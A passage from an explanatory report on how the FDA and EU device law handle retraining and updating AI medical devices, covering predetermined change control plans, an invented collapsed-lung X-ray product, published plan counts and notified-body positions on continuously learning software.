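Like the invented product, the feeding-tube software reads chest X-rays and moves urgent ones up the radiologist's queue. In the FDA's scenario, its manufacturer trains a collapsed-lung detector on the same database of images and finds that it performs as well as the feeding-tube model. The manufacturer still has to submit a new application, because the plan did not include this function.

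Listing a change doesn't guarantee that the FDA will accept it. The device must keep its intended use and, in general, should also keep its indications for use, which specify the condition and the patients it is for. The agency considers most changes to the indications too hard to assess before the manufacturer has made them. It allows for exceptions, such as adding another device or component that doctors can use with the product.

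### The modification protocol

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The FDA divides it into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, and wants all four parts to cover every change on the list. One method can serve several changes, and a table at the end of the protocol can show which methods apply to which change.

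Under data management, the manufacturer explains how it will collect and label new data, how it will add them to the older data or substitute them, and how it will keep the test set away from everyone who trains and tunes the model. The test images should generally come from several hospitals that supplied no training images. If the manufacturer plans to use a test set more than once, the FDA asks how it will stop its developers from learning too much about those images. A developer who retrains twice a year would soon face this problem. The agency also asks what would prevent someone from adding or deleting data to damage the model, the kind of poisoning attack that worries González and colleagues.

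The manufacturer also has to define a reference standard, which is the best available way to establish each patient's true condition. If clinicians make this judgement, the protocol states how many take part, their qualifications, what information they see and how they settle disagreements. The FDA is strict about this. In the ventilator example in the table, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but needs a new application because it has to use a different reference standard.

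In the retraining section, the manufacturer identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a date, a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift. If the manufacturer also intends to change the model's design, for example by adding layers to a neural network, it has to justify each change. It also explains how it will limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training images so closely that it does worse on others.

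For performance evaluation, the manufacturer chooses the measures, the statistical tests and the results a new version must achieve. It commits to these before the new version exists, so it can't lower the standard after seeing a disappointing result. The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the most recent version. Comparing it only with the most recent version would allow small losses to add up. If a manufacturer accepted a loss of two percentage points each time, a sensitivity of 92% could fall to 82% after five updates. The tests also have to cover aspects of performance that the manufacturer did not intend to change, since raising sensitivity can lower specificity.

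The update procedures cover who installs the new version and how the manufacturer will tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards. The FDA also asks, in an appendix, whether hospitals will be able to decline an update and whether the manufacturer can restore the previous version if something goes wrong.

### The impact assessment and the FDA's review

In the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. The FDA asks the manufacturer to compare the device after each change with the original, then to consider how the changes affect each other and their combined effect. In the invented product, for example, adding many X-rays from a third manufacturer's machine could make the model worse on the two makes it already supports, and testing the new machine separately would not reveal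 this.

FDA staff then review the plan together with the device. To authorise both, they must conclude that the device meets the legal standard with every change on the list. They can ask for revisions, and if problems remain, they may still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan. The FDA encourages manufacturers to get feedback on a draft plan through its Q-Submission Program before they apply.

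A manufacturer can add a plan after its device is on the market. However, in *Small Change*, a commentary on a blog about FDA law, the regulatory expert Baumhardt (2025) regrets that companies still can't do this through a Special 510(k), a streamlined application for changes to a manufacturer's own device. They may be able to use a Special 510(k) to revise an existing plan.

The FDA authorises a plan for a specific version of a device. If the manufacturer later makes a significant change that the plan doesn't cover, it must establish the plan again for the changed device in its new application, as officials explained in the FDA webinar.

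### Manual and automatic updates

The manufacturer must state whether people or software will make each change. The FDA calls a change automatic if software implements it, and also calls this "continuous learning". A change is manual if any step needs human input, review or a decision. By that definition, a retrained model that the developer's staff test and approve is a manual update, even if hospital computers install it without anyone's help.

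The guidance covers both kinds. The FDA "will consider" plans for automatic changes, but it regards them as more complex and recommends discussing them with the agency first. It suggests that manufacturers set boundaries, or "guardrails", on what an automatic update may do. Its other recommendations also apply, including that manufacturers define specific changes and acceptance criteria in advance. To satisfy them, a continuously learning version of the invented product would probably need built-in software that tests each change against those criteria and blocks any that fail.

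Under its guidance, the FDA is willing to consider a model that keeps learning after release, but only if it changes within limits the agency has reviewed and undergoes tests the agency has agreed to. In all six of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer makes and tests the change. MedTech Dive, reporting on the guidance in December 2024, described the AI devices then on the market as locked.

### What users must be told

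The FDA wants the labelling, including the instructions for use, to tell doctors and hospitals that the device uses machine learning, that it has an authorised plan, and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer adds a description of what changed, a summary of current performance and information about the data it used. The labelling should leave out changes the manufacturer has not yet made, since these could mislead users. If it presents a future change as already complete, the FDA may treat the device as misbranded, which violates the Act.

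The public can also learn about the plan from the summary that accompanies the authorisation. The FDA recommends that this summary include the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance each change must achieve and how users will hear about updates. Companies may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

These measures only partly solve Hatherley's problem of update opacity, because average figures don't explain why the answer changed for a particular patient. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether they will run earlier patients' data through the new version and report differences that matter for care, but doesn't require them to do so.

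### Failed tests and departures from the plan

In the modification protocol, the manufacturer should commit to recording any "unresolvable" failure in testing and to not releasing the change. The FDA does not count a failure as unresolvable if an investigation traces it to a cause unrelated to the plan, and the manufacturer may then test again. For example, if a damaged hard drive corrupted some of the test images, the developer of the invented product could replace the files and repeat the test. If the retrained model missed too many collapsed lungs, the developer would have to keep the old version in use. Baumhardt notes that this distinction is new in the final guidance. The distinction is sensible, but it relies on honest investigation, because a company that repeats a test often enough may eventually pass by luck.

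A manufacturer departs from its plan if it does not or cannot follow it, for example by releasing a version that failed its acceptance criteria. Significant changes outside the plan probably need a new application first, and a company that releases them without one risks having its device classed as "adulterated and misbranded". The FDA can then take legal action, including seizing products or seeking a court order. A manufacturer can choose not to make a planned change, or submit a new application for it instead.

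### A plan for the invented product

Suppose the developer of the invented collapsed-lung software applies for a 510(k) and wants to prepare for the three changes it plans. An outline of the plan could look like this, with all figures invented.

| Change | How the developer makes it | Acceptance criterion | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining twice a year | Same model design and inputs, with recent and older X-rays of adults; staff approve one new version for all hospitals | Sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 89%, with neither more than two points below the original version or the one in use | In the plan |
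| Third make of X-ray machine | Test the existing model first, then set a separate threshold or retrain if necessary | Sensitivity and specificity no more than three points below those on the two existing makes, which must still meet the retraining criterion | In the plan |
| Extension to children | Retrain and test on children's X-rays | Sensitivity of at least 90% and specificity of at least 89% in each age group, with results for adults still meeting the retraining criterion | Probably in a new 510(k) |

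Retraining is the easiest planned change to justify. The developer would test the new version, the original and the one in use on the same recent X-rays. The new version would also have to meet fixed minimum values, set two points below the original version's results. These minimums are needed because drift may already have worsened the older versions' performance, so a new version could match them and still miss too many cases.

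If sensitivity fell by two percentage points, the software would miss four more cases in 200. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small, so the developer would need a test set with many more than the original 200 cases of collapsed lung.

The plan would name the new machine's model or set minimum technical specifications for it, as the FDA's skin lesion example does for cameras. It would also have to describe both remedies, a new threshold and retraining, so that the developer could use either. As in the FDA's feeding-tube example, performance on the new machine would have to be statistically equivalent to performance on the old ones. A gap as large as the one Blum and colleagues found between makes of mammography machine would fail this test by a wide margin. The test is less precise than the one for retraining because each machine has X-rayed different patients, and some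 groups may include more difficult cases.

Extending the invented product to children would be hard to get authorised in advance. Its indications cover only adults, so they would have to change, and FDA staff would have to judge the software's safety in children before seeing any results from children. The developer could ask for an exception in a Q-Submission meeting but should expect to file a new 510(k).

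The developer could instead seek clearance for both adults and children from the start. The plan could then include retraining to improve results in children, since the FDA may accept improvements for a group the device already covers. But the developer would need enough children's X-rays before launch to show that the first version works in children, which could delay the product for adults. If the developer expects most early customers to be general hospitals, starting with adults is probably better.

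### Objections to the plans

Manufacturers may find the plans too narrow for the updates they most want to make. In the count by Wu and colleagues, the most common update was a new prediction task, which would usually change the indications for use and so fall outside a plan. New kinds of input and retraining fit the plans better but were much rarer.

The narrowness makes sense because FDA staff have to approve a change before it exists. They can do this for retraining because they have seen how the original model performed on the same task, but they have no such basis for judging a fracture detector that nobody has built yet. The FDA also indicates that more thorough testing can support a broader range of changes. The count predates the final guidance and may understate the demand for retraining, because a plan removes some of the regulatory work that discouraged it, though not the cost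 of data and labelling.

A second worry is that the guidance is not binding. The FDA describes it as the agency's current thinking and could revise it, so a developer can't be certain that a plan that follows its recommendations will be authorised. The legal position is firmer once the FDA has authorised a plan, because section 515C, which Congress enacted, exempts changes consistent with the plan from a new application. The authorisation letter also identifies the plan by title and version, so both sides know which document applies. The uncertainty is mostly about what the agency will accept, and a Q-Submission can reduce it.

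The lack of numbers is a harder criticism to answer. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will detect a decline in performance or new risks after an update, but it does not state how large a decline should prompt action or how often to check. Its examples use placeholders such as "y%" and "z%" for the baseline sensitivity and the acceptable loss. A single figure for all devices would make little sense, because a missed collapsed lung does more harm than a slightly inaccurate measurement. Still, two companies with similar products could choose quite different limits, and each would have to persuade FDA reviewers separately.

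The agency has recognised the gap and asked the public which measures of real-world performance to use and what should trigger a response. That consultation closed on 1 December 2025, according to Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*. The FDA also published broader draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their lives. Baumhardt argues that the FDA should ideally have finished this broader guidance before the document on change plans, because developers would look to it for advice on data and design. The draft was still unfinished in October 2026, when the FDA listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

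## What the FDA has authorised so far

The FDA's guidance allows a manufacturer to propose a model that keeps learning after release. The agency's public list of AI-enabled devices is the place to start when checking whether it has ever authorised one.

### How many devices have a change plan

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update on 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The latest decision on the list dates from 29 June. Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the same total and counts 1,230 entries in radiology. Manufacturers took the 510(k) route for 1,553 of the entries, De Novo for 40 and PMA for 21. None of the devices uses generative AI, so the problem of a supplier replacing a language model mostly concerns future products.

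Each entry is an authorisation, so a device that the FDA has cleared three times can appear three times. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review using FDA data up to April 2026, found that 1,080 radiology entries covered 870 separate devices. The list is also incomplete. The FDA compiles it mainly by searching its public documents for AI-related terms. It adds some devices long after authorising them, so the count for a given year rises from one update to the next.

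Few of these devices have a PCCP. The newest study covering all medical specialties is *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). It found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

The share of authorisations with a plan seems to be growing. For 2025 alone, IntuitionLabs cites a count of 30 plans among 295 clearances, or 10.2%. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by Innolitics, another consultancy, found references to a plan in 12 of the 86 authorisations from April to June 2026, or 14%. These counts use different methods, so the exact rise is uncertain. In June 2026 the FDA also included "With Predetermined Change Control Plan" in the name of the new device type for radiological measurement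 software, according to its log of announcements, *CDRH New* (2026).

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible "missed opportunity" and suspect that there are unidentified barriers. One explanation may be that the alternative is often quick. In the quarter Innolitics examined, the median decision took 29 days for a streamlined Special 510(k) and 170.5 days for a traditional 510(k). Lunit used a Special 510(k) to change its mammography model, and Imeka used one to extend its brain-scan software to adolescents. A company that updates its model every year or two may prefer an occasional short application to writing a plan and defending it before launch.

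Imeka's clearance is also mildly encouraging for the developer of the invented collapsed-lung software, who wants to add children later. But the FDA might not accept the shorter application for that change, because babies' chest X-rays probably differ from adults' much more than teenagers' brain scans do.

### How researchers find the plans

The FDA's 510(k) database has a field for whether an authorisation includes a plan, and the device's public summary may describe the plan. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with a plan, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. For nine of the 34, the database entry was "No" although the summary showed that the FDA had authorised a plan, and the study's reviewers had to resolve the conflict by hand. A search of the database alone would have missed these nine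 plans, about a quarter of the total.

Dabek and colleagues began with 2023, so their study leaves out the plan that the FDA authorised in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps users take ultrasound images of the heart. A search for AI devices also misses any whose public documents don't mention AI.

None of these methods measures how often manufacturers use their plans. An update under a plan creates no new entry on the list, so the list does not show whether the 43 plans have led to many updates or none. Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*, a trade report on the plans, notes that outsiders still have little way to tell whether the plans save manufacturers as much time as they hoped.

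### Updates to Fibresolve and HeartFocus

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) is one of the most detailed published accounts of an update under a plan. It describes the second version of Fibresolve, the software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans. The FDA authorised Fibresolve through the De Novo route in 2024. Several of the researchers work for its manufacturer, Imvaria.

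Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, Imvaria added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath). The software combines the results of the two models. If the clinical data are missing, it uses version 1. The FDA's guidance allows this kind of limited change to a device's inputs.

Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. It could perform worse than the original by no more than a non-inferiority margin, which Imvaria set in advance at 10 percentage points. Imvaria ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity was 41.0% for version 1 and 44.6% for version 2, which correctly identified three more patients with the disease. Specificity was 86.6% for version 1 and 88.0% for version 2.

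Version 2 passed because even the low end of the estimate put its sensitivity only 1.2 percentage points below version 1's. The test did not show that version 2 is better, since chance could explain a gain this small. The margin was also generous, because version 1 detected 41% of cases and version 2's true sensitivity could have been little more than 31% and still fallen within it, close to the plan's absolute minimum of 30%.

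People at Imvaria chose the change, built the new version and tested it before deployment, so it was a manual update under the FDA's definition. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues contrast this single planned modification with retraining the model freely. The update was also not a response to drift. Imvaria trained the new part on the same group of patients as version 1, and the test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018. The comparison is fair to both versions, but it doesn't measure how well either one works with today's scanners and patients.

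A plan also doesn't cover every change a manufacturer later wants to make. HeartFocus, made by DESKi, guides clinicians as they take ultrasound images of the heart. According to Innolitics, the FDA authorised its plan with an earlier traditional 510(k). DESKi still filed a Special 510(k) when it changed the software's guidance, and the FDA cleared that filing in June 2026.

Most of the planned changes in the radiology review were retraining, support for more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. In other fields, the FDA has authorised plans for adding a compatible component or a human genetic variant, according to a speaker quoted by RAPS. In these examples, manufacturers specify a change and then test it, rather than letting the model determine the change.

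### The search for a continuously learning device

Neither the studies of change plans nor the general accounts of the US market name an authorised device that changes its own parameters in use without someone deciding to release the change. González and colleagues describe the FDA's draft guidance as recommendations for medical software "that continues to learn", which could easily make readers think such software is already on sale.

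Recent papers suggest that the FDA has authorised no device that keeps learning on its own after approval, or that any such device would be a rare exception. *AEGIS*, published in October 2026, reports that AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorisation. A November 2026 paper on sensors for antibiotic resistance states that a predetermined change control plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

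The FDA's product codes provide more direct evidence. Every device gets a code for its type. The definition of QIH, the code for automated image-processing software, excludes "adaptive AI algorithms", so a manufacturer could not use it for a continuously learning model. According to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, QIH was the most common code among the 211 devices that the FDA added to its list in July 2025. Not every other code excludes adaptive algorithms.

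The US half of the common claim is therefore right about what the FDA is willing to consider, but there is no known case of the agency authorising continuous learning. The public record can't rule one out, because the AI list has no column for whether a model is locked and manufacturers' summaries are often too brief to tell. But the manufacturer of such a device would have had good reason to advertise it as the first of its kind.

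### Devices that adjust to one patient

Some devices can appear to learn continuously because their fixed algorithm takes the user's recent data as an input. Certain insulin pumps, for example, estimate from recent doses how much insulin a patient usually needs and adjust later doses to match. The formula that turns the estimate into a dose stays the same as the estimate changes. The manufacturer can test that formula before sale with simulated patients and set limits on the doses it can produce.

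Myosmart, a control system for artificial arms that the FDA cleared in April 2026, is a less obvious case. According to Innolitics, it uses electrical signals from the wearer's muscles to identify the intended movement, and a clinician calibrates it for each wearer. Calibration may well change some of the model's parameters, because two people's muscles produce different signals. This is still not continuous learning, because a clinician does the calibration and can check the result before the wearer relies on it.

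The distinction would be harder to draw if a device recalibrated its model automatically while someone was using it. Even then, an error would affect only that person, whereas a mistake learned by the collapsed-lung software could affect every later patient in the hospital.

### What the public summaries leave out

In the study by Dabek and colleagues, 90% of the plans had a public list of changes, 83% had a public protocol for making and testing them, 74% had a public description of how the manufacturer would notify users, and 72% had a public impact assessment. Eglovitch reports that 70% of manufacturers with a notification plan would notify users through the labelling or instructions for use, but only 30% would contact them directly. A radiologist who never rereads the instructions could easily miss an update.

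An element counted towards these percentages even if it was mentioned only briefly. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* also scored how complete the information was, on a scale from 0 to 8. The 34 devices' scores covered the whole range and averaged 5. The reviewers found no public commitments to monitor performance continuously and no stated level of drift that would trigger retraining.

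Readers may learn little about a device's planned changes from its public summary. The summary for BoneMRI, software that produces CT-like images of bone from MRI scans, lacks a detailed method for making and testing the changes. The original summary for Acorn 3D Software, which builds three-dimensional models from scans, did not describe the plan, although a later one did.

Manufacturers disclosed no more before plans became common. Wu and colleagues found six retrained devices, only three of which came with any figure for the amount of new data. For one heart-scan product, the manufacturer said only that "the algorithm was retrained on a larger database".

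Critics object because hospitals need this information to decide whether to trust an update. A hospital that knew the plan's minimum sensitivity could compare it with its own results, and one that knew what would trigger retraining could warn the manufacturer when its patients changed. The radiology review recommends that the FDA require standardised public reporting before it authorises a plan.

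The FDA acknowledges that the documents it releases omit most of what applicants submit, so a detail missing from a public summary may still be in the plan itself. The agency encourages manufacturers to include "appropriate information in their public summaries", particularly so that it can identify devices built on language models. But manufacturers want to protect their designs. Imvaria, for example, treats Fibresolve's full specifications and training procedure as proprietary.

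Confidentiality is a reasonable argument for withholding a model's design, but a weak one for withholding its minimum sensitivity or the date of its last update, because a competitor could do little with that information. The FDA already recommends publishing the performance that each change must achieve, so on that point the critics are mainly asking it to make this a requirement. Publishing the triggers for retraining would go beyond what the FDA recommends.

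In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt several types of radiology AI from 510(k) review, partly because there are limits to what monitoring can show after a device goes on sale, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The petition covered software that moves urgent scans up the queue, as the invented product does. The FDA published another notice on the exemption in September, so the question may still be open.

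Congress has also told the agency to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform in use. According to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, opinion is divided, and some of those involved consider the existing powers sufficient. The developer of the invented software does not need to wait for the outcome. It could publish a dated note with each new version, giving the software's sensitivity and specificity for each make of X-ray machine, without revealing how the model works.

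## Changing a certified model under EU device law

The MDR, the EU's main device law, doesn't prohibit developers from retraining a model. It doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and several of its provisions provide for changes to devices. As Prinz and colleagues note, Article 10 requires manufacturers to take changes in a device's design into account "in a timely manner". A manufacturer must also explain how it manages design changes in the quality system documents it submits to its notified body. The restrictions on changing a model come from the procedure for approving changes and from the way notified bodies apply it.

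### The requirement for repeatable results

Section 17.1 of Annex I comes closest to a ban on learning. It requires manufacturers to design software to ensure repeatability, reliability and performance in line with its intended use. Hogan Lovells observes that if repeatability meant the same output from the same input forever, no learning device could comply. Prinz and colleagues reject that reading because it could make even an ordinary software update or security patch a breach of the rule. In their view, results have to be repeatable between one change and the next, so that people can trace an output.

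The MDR probably allows a device's outputs to change between versions, since it has a procedure for approving changes and would hardly need one if outputs could never change. On this reading, periodic retraining is not a problem, because each version is locked. A continuously learning model would be harder to defend. Its manufacturer would probably have to record the model's state after every change to be able to reproduce the result a doctor saw on a particular day.

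### How the certificate covers one design

To get a device certified, the manufacturer writes technical documentation describing the device's design, manufacture and performance. For the invented collapsed-lung software, this would include the model's design and test results. Staff at the notified body who know the technology and its clinical use examine this documentation and can ask for more tests or evidence. If the device meets the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. Annex IX of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), the MDR, requires the certificate to contain the data needed to identify the approved design.

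Under Section 4.10 of Annex IX, the manufacturer needs the notified body's approval for any change to the certified design that could affect the device's safety and performance or the conditions prescribed for its use. The manufacturer describes the planned change, and the notified body decides whether it requires a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the existing certificate. For a supplement, it assesses only the change.

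The wording of section 4.10 covers improvements as well as losses, so a retrained model that detects more collapsed lungs still needs approval. It also sets no minimum size for the effect, unlike the FDA's default rule for 510(k) devices, which applies to changes that could *significantly* affect safety or effectiveness. In this respect, section 4.10 is closer to the FDA's stricter rule for PMA devices.

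A developer that retrains periodically can follow this procedure because it has a finished version to submit, but a developer of a continuously learning model never has one. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026), which applies from February 2027, gives a notified body up to 30 days for its first review of a planned change, during which a model that updated itself every night could change 30 times.

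After certification, notified bodies audit manufacturers at least once a year and may sample devices from the market. If a sample differs from the approved design or from the specifications in the technical documentation, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate. A copy of the collapsed-lung software that had been learning in a hospital for a month would no longer match the approved design, unless that design included the learning.

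### Different rules for different risk classes

The heading of section 4 limits section 4.10 to class III devices and certain class IIb devices, mainly implants, though legal commentary often presents section 4.10 as the rule for all certified devices. For other devices in classes IIa and IIb, the notified body certifies the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical documentation of representative products. Section 2.4 requires the manufacturer to report plans for substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices it covers, but retraining one existing model is hard to classify as either.

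Manufacturers of these devices still can't change them freely. COCIR, the European trade association for makers of radiology equipment and healthcare IT, points to Annex VII of the MDR in *Artificial Intelligence in EU Medical Device Legislation* (2021). Notified bodies must have procedures and contracts for assessing changes to a device's approved design or intended use, and manufacturers must seek approval before making changes that may affect compliance. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies, similarly says in *MDR Certification Process* (2026) that manufacturers need a process for reporting planned substantial changes to their devices and quality system, and that the exact duty depends on the conformity assessment route.

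For software in class IIa or IIb, the contract with the notified body matters about as much as Annex IX. A large company may benefit from sampling, because its notified body might not examine the file for every product. A company with a single product benefits much less, because that product is the only one the notified body can sample.

The developer of the invented software needs to settle the software's class before planning updates. If the notified body accepts class IIa or IIb, the developer's contract specifies which retrained versions it must submit. If missed cases put the software in class III, section 4.10 applies directly, and every version that could perform differently needs approval.

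### Which changes count as significant

People in the industry usually call a change that needs prior approval a significant change. The term has no formal legal definition under the MDR and has caused disputes, according to Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Manufacturers often turn to MDCG 2020-3, a document from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of member-state representatives. But the current revision, *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (2023), addresses a narrower question than the one facing a manufacturer with an MDR certificate.

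The MDCG wrote the guidance for "legacy devices". Most of these have certificates under the directives that the MDR replaced. Others didn't need a notified body under those directives but need one now. Manufacturers may keep selling legacy devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, if, among other conditions, they don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. A manufacturer that makes such a change loses this right and must have the changed device certified under the MDR.

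A significant change is therefore a much greater burden for the maker of a legacy device than for a manufacturer with an MDR certificate, who may need only a supplement. This could be one reason people believe that EU law prevents AI models from being changed after certification. A company with an older AI product had good reason not to retrain it before getting an MDR certificate, but that reason no longer applies once the product has the certificate.

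Manufacturers can still use the examples in the MDCG's guidance, although the MDCG states that the guidance doesn't cover how manufacturers submit changes to an approved design or how notified bodies assess them. The MDCG treats a new medical indication, patient population or type of user as a significant change, but does not treat restricting the intended purpose as one. A design change is not significant if it leaves the device's control mechanism, operating principle, energy source and alarms unchanged and does not make the device less safe, less effective or harder to use. Software has its own flowchart, in which a changed algorithm is significant and a minor bug fix is not.

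The borrowed MDCG test for design changes is whether a change makes the device worse, but section 4.10 applies to any change that could affect the device. A class III manufacturer that relied on the MDCG test alone might release an improved model and only later learn that it had needed approval.

Prinz and colleagues also cite a 2014 guide from the Notified Body Operations Group (NBOG) that deals directly with software changes and was also written under the old directives. The NBOG counted a change to an algorithm as substantial if it affected diagnosis or therapy. Adding an alarm was also substantial, but a small change to the appearance of the user interface was not. Prinz and colleagues also describe a classification by Zinchenko and co-authors, who applied the same approach to AI models.

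For devices certified under the MDR, Team-NB refers manufacturers to a separate paper on the criteria for reporting changes, written by NBCG-Med, a coordination group of notified bodies. The developer should ask its notified body which criteria it uses, preferably before signing the contract. As part of the proposed reform of the MDR, MedTech Europe (2026), a manufacturers' trade association, supports a clearer distinction between changes that need approval and those that manufacturers can make without prior notification.

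### The invented product's three changes

The table applies section 4.10 and the borrowed guidance to the three changes planned for the invented collapsed-lung software.

| Change | Section 4.10, if the software is in class III | Zinchenko and co-authors | MDCG guidance, used by analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining twice a year | Needs approval because it could affect performance | Significant if it improves the detection rate | Significant if retraining counts as changing the algorithm |
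| Third make of X-ray machine | Needs approval because it could affect performance and conditions of use | Significant | Unclear if only the threshold changes; otherwise as for retraining |
| Extension to children | Needs approval, probably with a new conformity assessment | Significant | Significant because it adds a patient population |

Retraining is the most debatable case under the borrowed guidance. The developer could argue that the algorithm stays the same because only the network's parameters change. This argument is weak under the NBOG's wording, since new parameters alter which X-rays the software flags, which can affect a diagnosis. The argument is irrelevant under section 4.10, because the effect on performance is what matters. A class III product retrained twice a year would need two approvals a year.

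Supporting the third make of X-ray machine could affect performance even if the developer only sets a separate threshold for it. If the instructions for use list the compatible machines, the change also alters the conditions of use. The developer could avoid some later requests by including a range of thresholds in the original technical documentation, with test results across the range. COCIR gives the example of a locked program that screens for tuberculosis at airports, where the user can choose a setting that detects more cases but raises more false alarms. If the notified body has assessed the whole range, changing the threshold within it doesn't produce a new device. This would have helped with a problem like the excess flags that Kelly and colleagues had to correct in London.

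The extension to children is a significant change under every test in the table. The developer would need a new intended purpose and clinical evidence from children. A developer can instead choose a route based on type examination, in which the notified body examines a representative sample of the device. On that route, a change to the intended purpose requires a new conformity assessment, according to Prinz and colleagues. The developer would probably have to submit a full application for this change in the United States too. The two markets differ much more on retraining, which an FDA-authorised change plan can cover in advance.

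### What notified bodies accept

In October 2023, IG-NB, the alliance of German notified bodies, still held that continuously learning devices could not in principle be certified, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023).

IG-NB softened its position in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices*, a new questionnaire for manufacturers adopted in November 2024 and published jointly with Team-NB. According to the questionnaire, manufacturers have found it difficult to prove that self-learning devices comply, so notified bodies generally regard such devices as impossible to certify for now. They allow an exception if the manufacturer has safeguards that keep the device working safely within the validated limits shown in its technical documentation.

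The reasoning also changed. The associations now accept that learning changes a device's performance, rather than insisting on a fixed stage of development. They write that such changes may count as significant "if they exceed a threshold", which implies that smaller changes might not. They give no figure for the threshold and leave each decision to the notified body. Elsewhere they ask whether the manufacturer has defined operational limits for the AI, such as a maximum dose, and how it ensures that the device stays within them. A manufacturer that wants to use the exception would need convincing answers to both questions.

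The questionnaire is not binding, and it leaves the AI Act's specific requirements to a later revision. Version 1.1 followed in December 2024. Team-NB (2026) still listed both that version and its own 2025 paper on the AI Act as active on 30 June 2026. In the 2025 paper, Team-NB says that notified bodies have assessed AI software for years, and asks for a common interpretation of "significant change" and of "substantial modification", the AI Act's term.

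Hogan Lovells attributes the strictness of notified bodies partly to European Court of Justice case law that has increased their risk of liability. If a model learned something harmful after certification, an injured patient might argue that the notified body should have assessed the change. A notified body takes much less legal risk by refusing an unfamiliar product than by certifying it.

### The argument for change within assessed limits

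COCIR argued in May 2021, more than three years before the joint questionnaire, that the MDR already allows some devices to learn in use. It reasoned that a manufacturer needs approval only for changes to the approved design, and that the design can include planned changes. The manufacturer describes in its technical documentation how the device may change, sets limits, and explains how it will keep the device within them. The notified body assesses the limits and the method along with everything else. If it certifies the device, later changes within those limits are part of the approved design and need no further approval.

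COCIR compares this with devices that already adjust themselves. A CT scanner recalibrates regularly to compensate for wear, and some sleep apnoea machines adjust the air pressure through the night to keep the patient's airway open. Notified bodies don't reassess these devices after each adjustment. COCIR sees no legal reason to treat software differently if its limits, such as a minimum sensitivity and specificity, are equally clear.

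The same reasoning could allow hospitals to retrain a product. In COCIR's example, a hospital uses software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and starts recording two more blood measurements. The manufacturer has already shown that these measurements work as inputs and described how to add them. The hospital can then follow that method to train its local copy on them, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device.

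COCIR also accepts that a device may not use learning to extend its use to patients for whom nobody has validated it, and that a significant change to the agreed method itself needs a new conformity assessment. For example, the invented software could not start reading children's X-rays just because a hospital had given it enough of them to learn from.

Prinz and colleagues reach much the same legal conclusion. They find that the MDR doesn't rule out approving changes in advance, and argue that a second assessment is pointless if the notified body has already examined the risks of a change. But in July 2023 they reported that continuously learning systems were not being approved as medical devices for the EU market. That may be consistent with COCIR's view, since COCIR was interpreting the law and this report describes practice.

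The comparison with calibration is weak because a technician can check a recalibrated scanner at once by scanning an object with known properties, but nobody can check so quickly whether a changed model still detects 90% of collapsed lungs. A hospital that confirmed a hypothetical ten cases a month would need 20 months to collect as many cases as the original test set contained. The software could test each change automatically on stored images, but these might not resemble the new patients or machines it was learning from. A limit on the maximum dose a device can recommend is much easier to enforce, because the software can check every dose before a patient receives it.

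The exception that notified bodies introduced in 2024 is close to COCIR's argument, since it also depends on keeping the device within what the manufacturer has validated. Notified bodies have therefore accepted the principle, at least on paper, but the 2023 finding remains the better guide to what happens in practice. Team-NB and IG-NB still present refusal as the normal outcome and give no example of a device that has qualified for the exception. Hogan Lovells, writing after EU bodies had published guidance on the AI Act in 2025, says it is uncertain how the conformity assessment of a learning device would work. A device may have qualified without publicity, particularly as the EU has no public list of AI devices like the FDA's.

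A developer who wants certification now should therefore submit a locked model and expect to seek approval for retrained versions. The developer can still use COCIR's argument for narrower changes, such as an adjustable threshold. The argument may become more useful once the AI Act's rule on changes planned in advance applies to medical devices.

### Devices that hospitals make or modify

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets hospitals and other health institutions in the EU make devices for their own use without a notified body or a CE mark. The devices must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements in Annex I, including repeatability. The exemption doesn't cover industrial-scale production.

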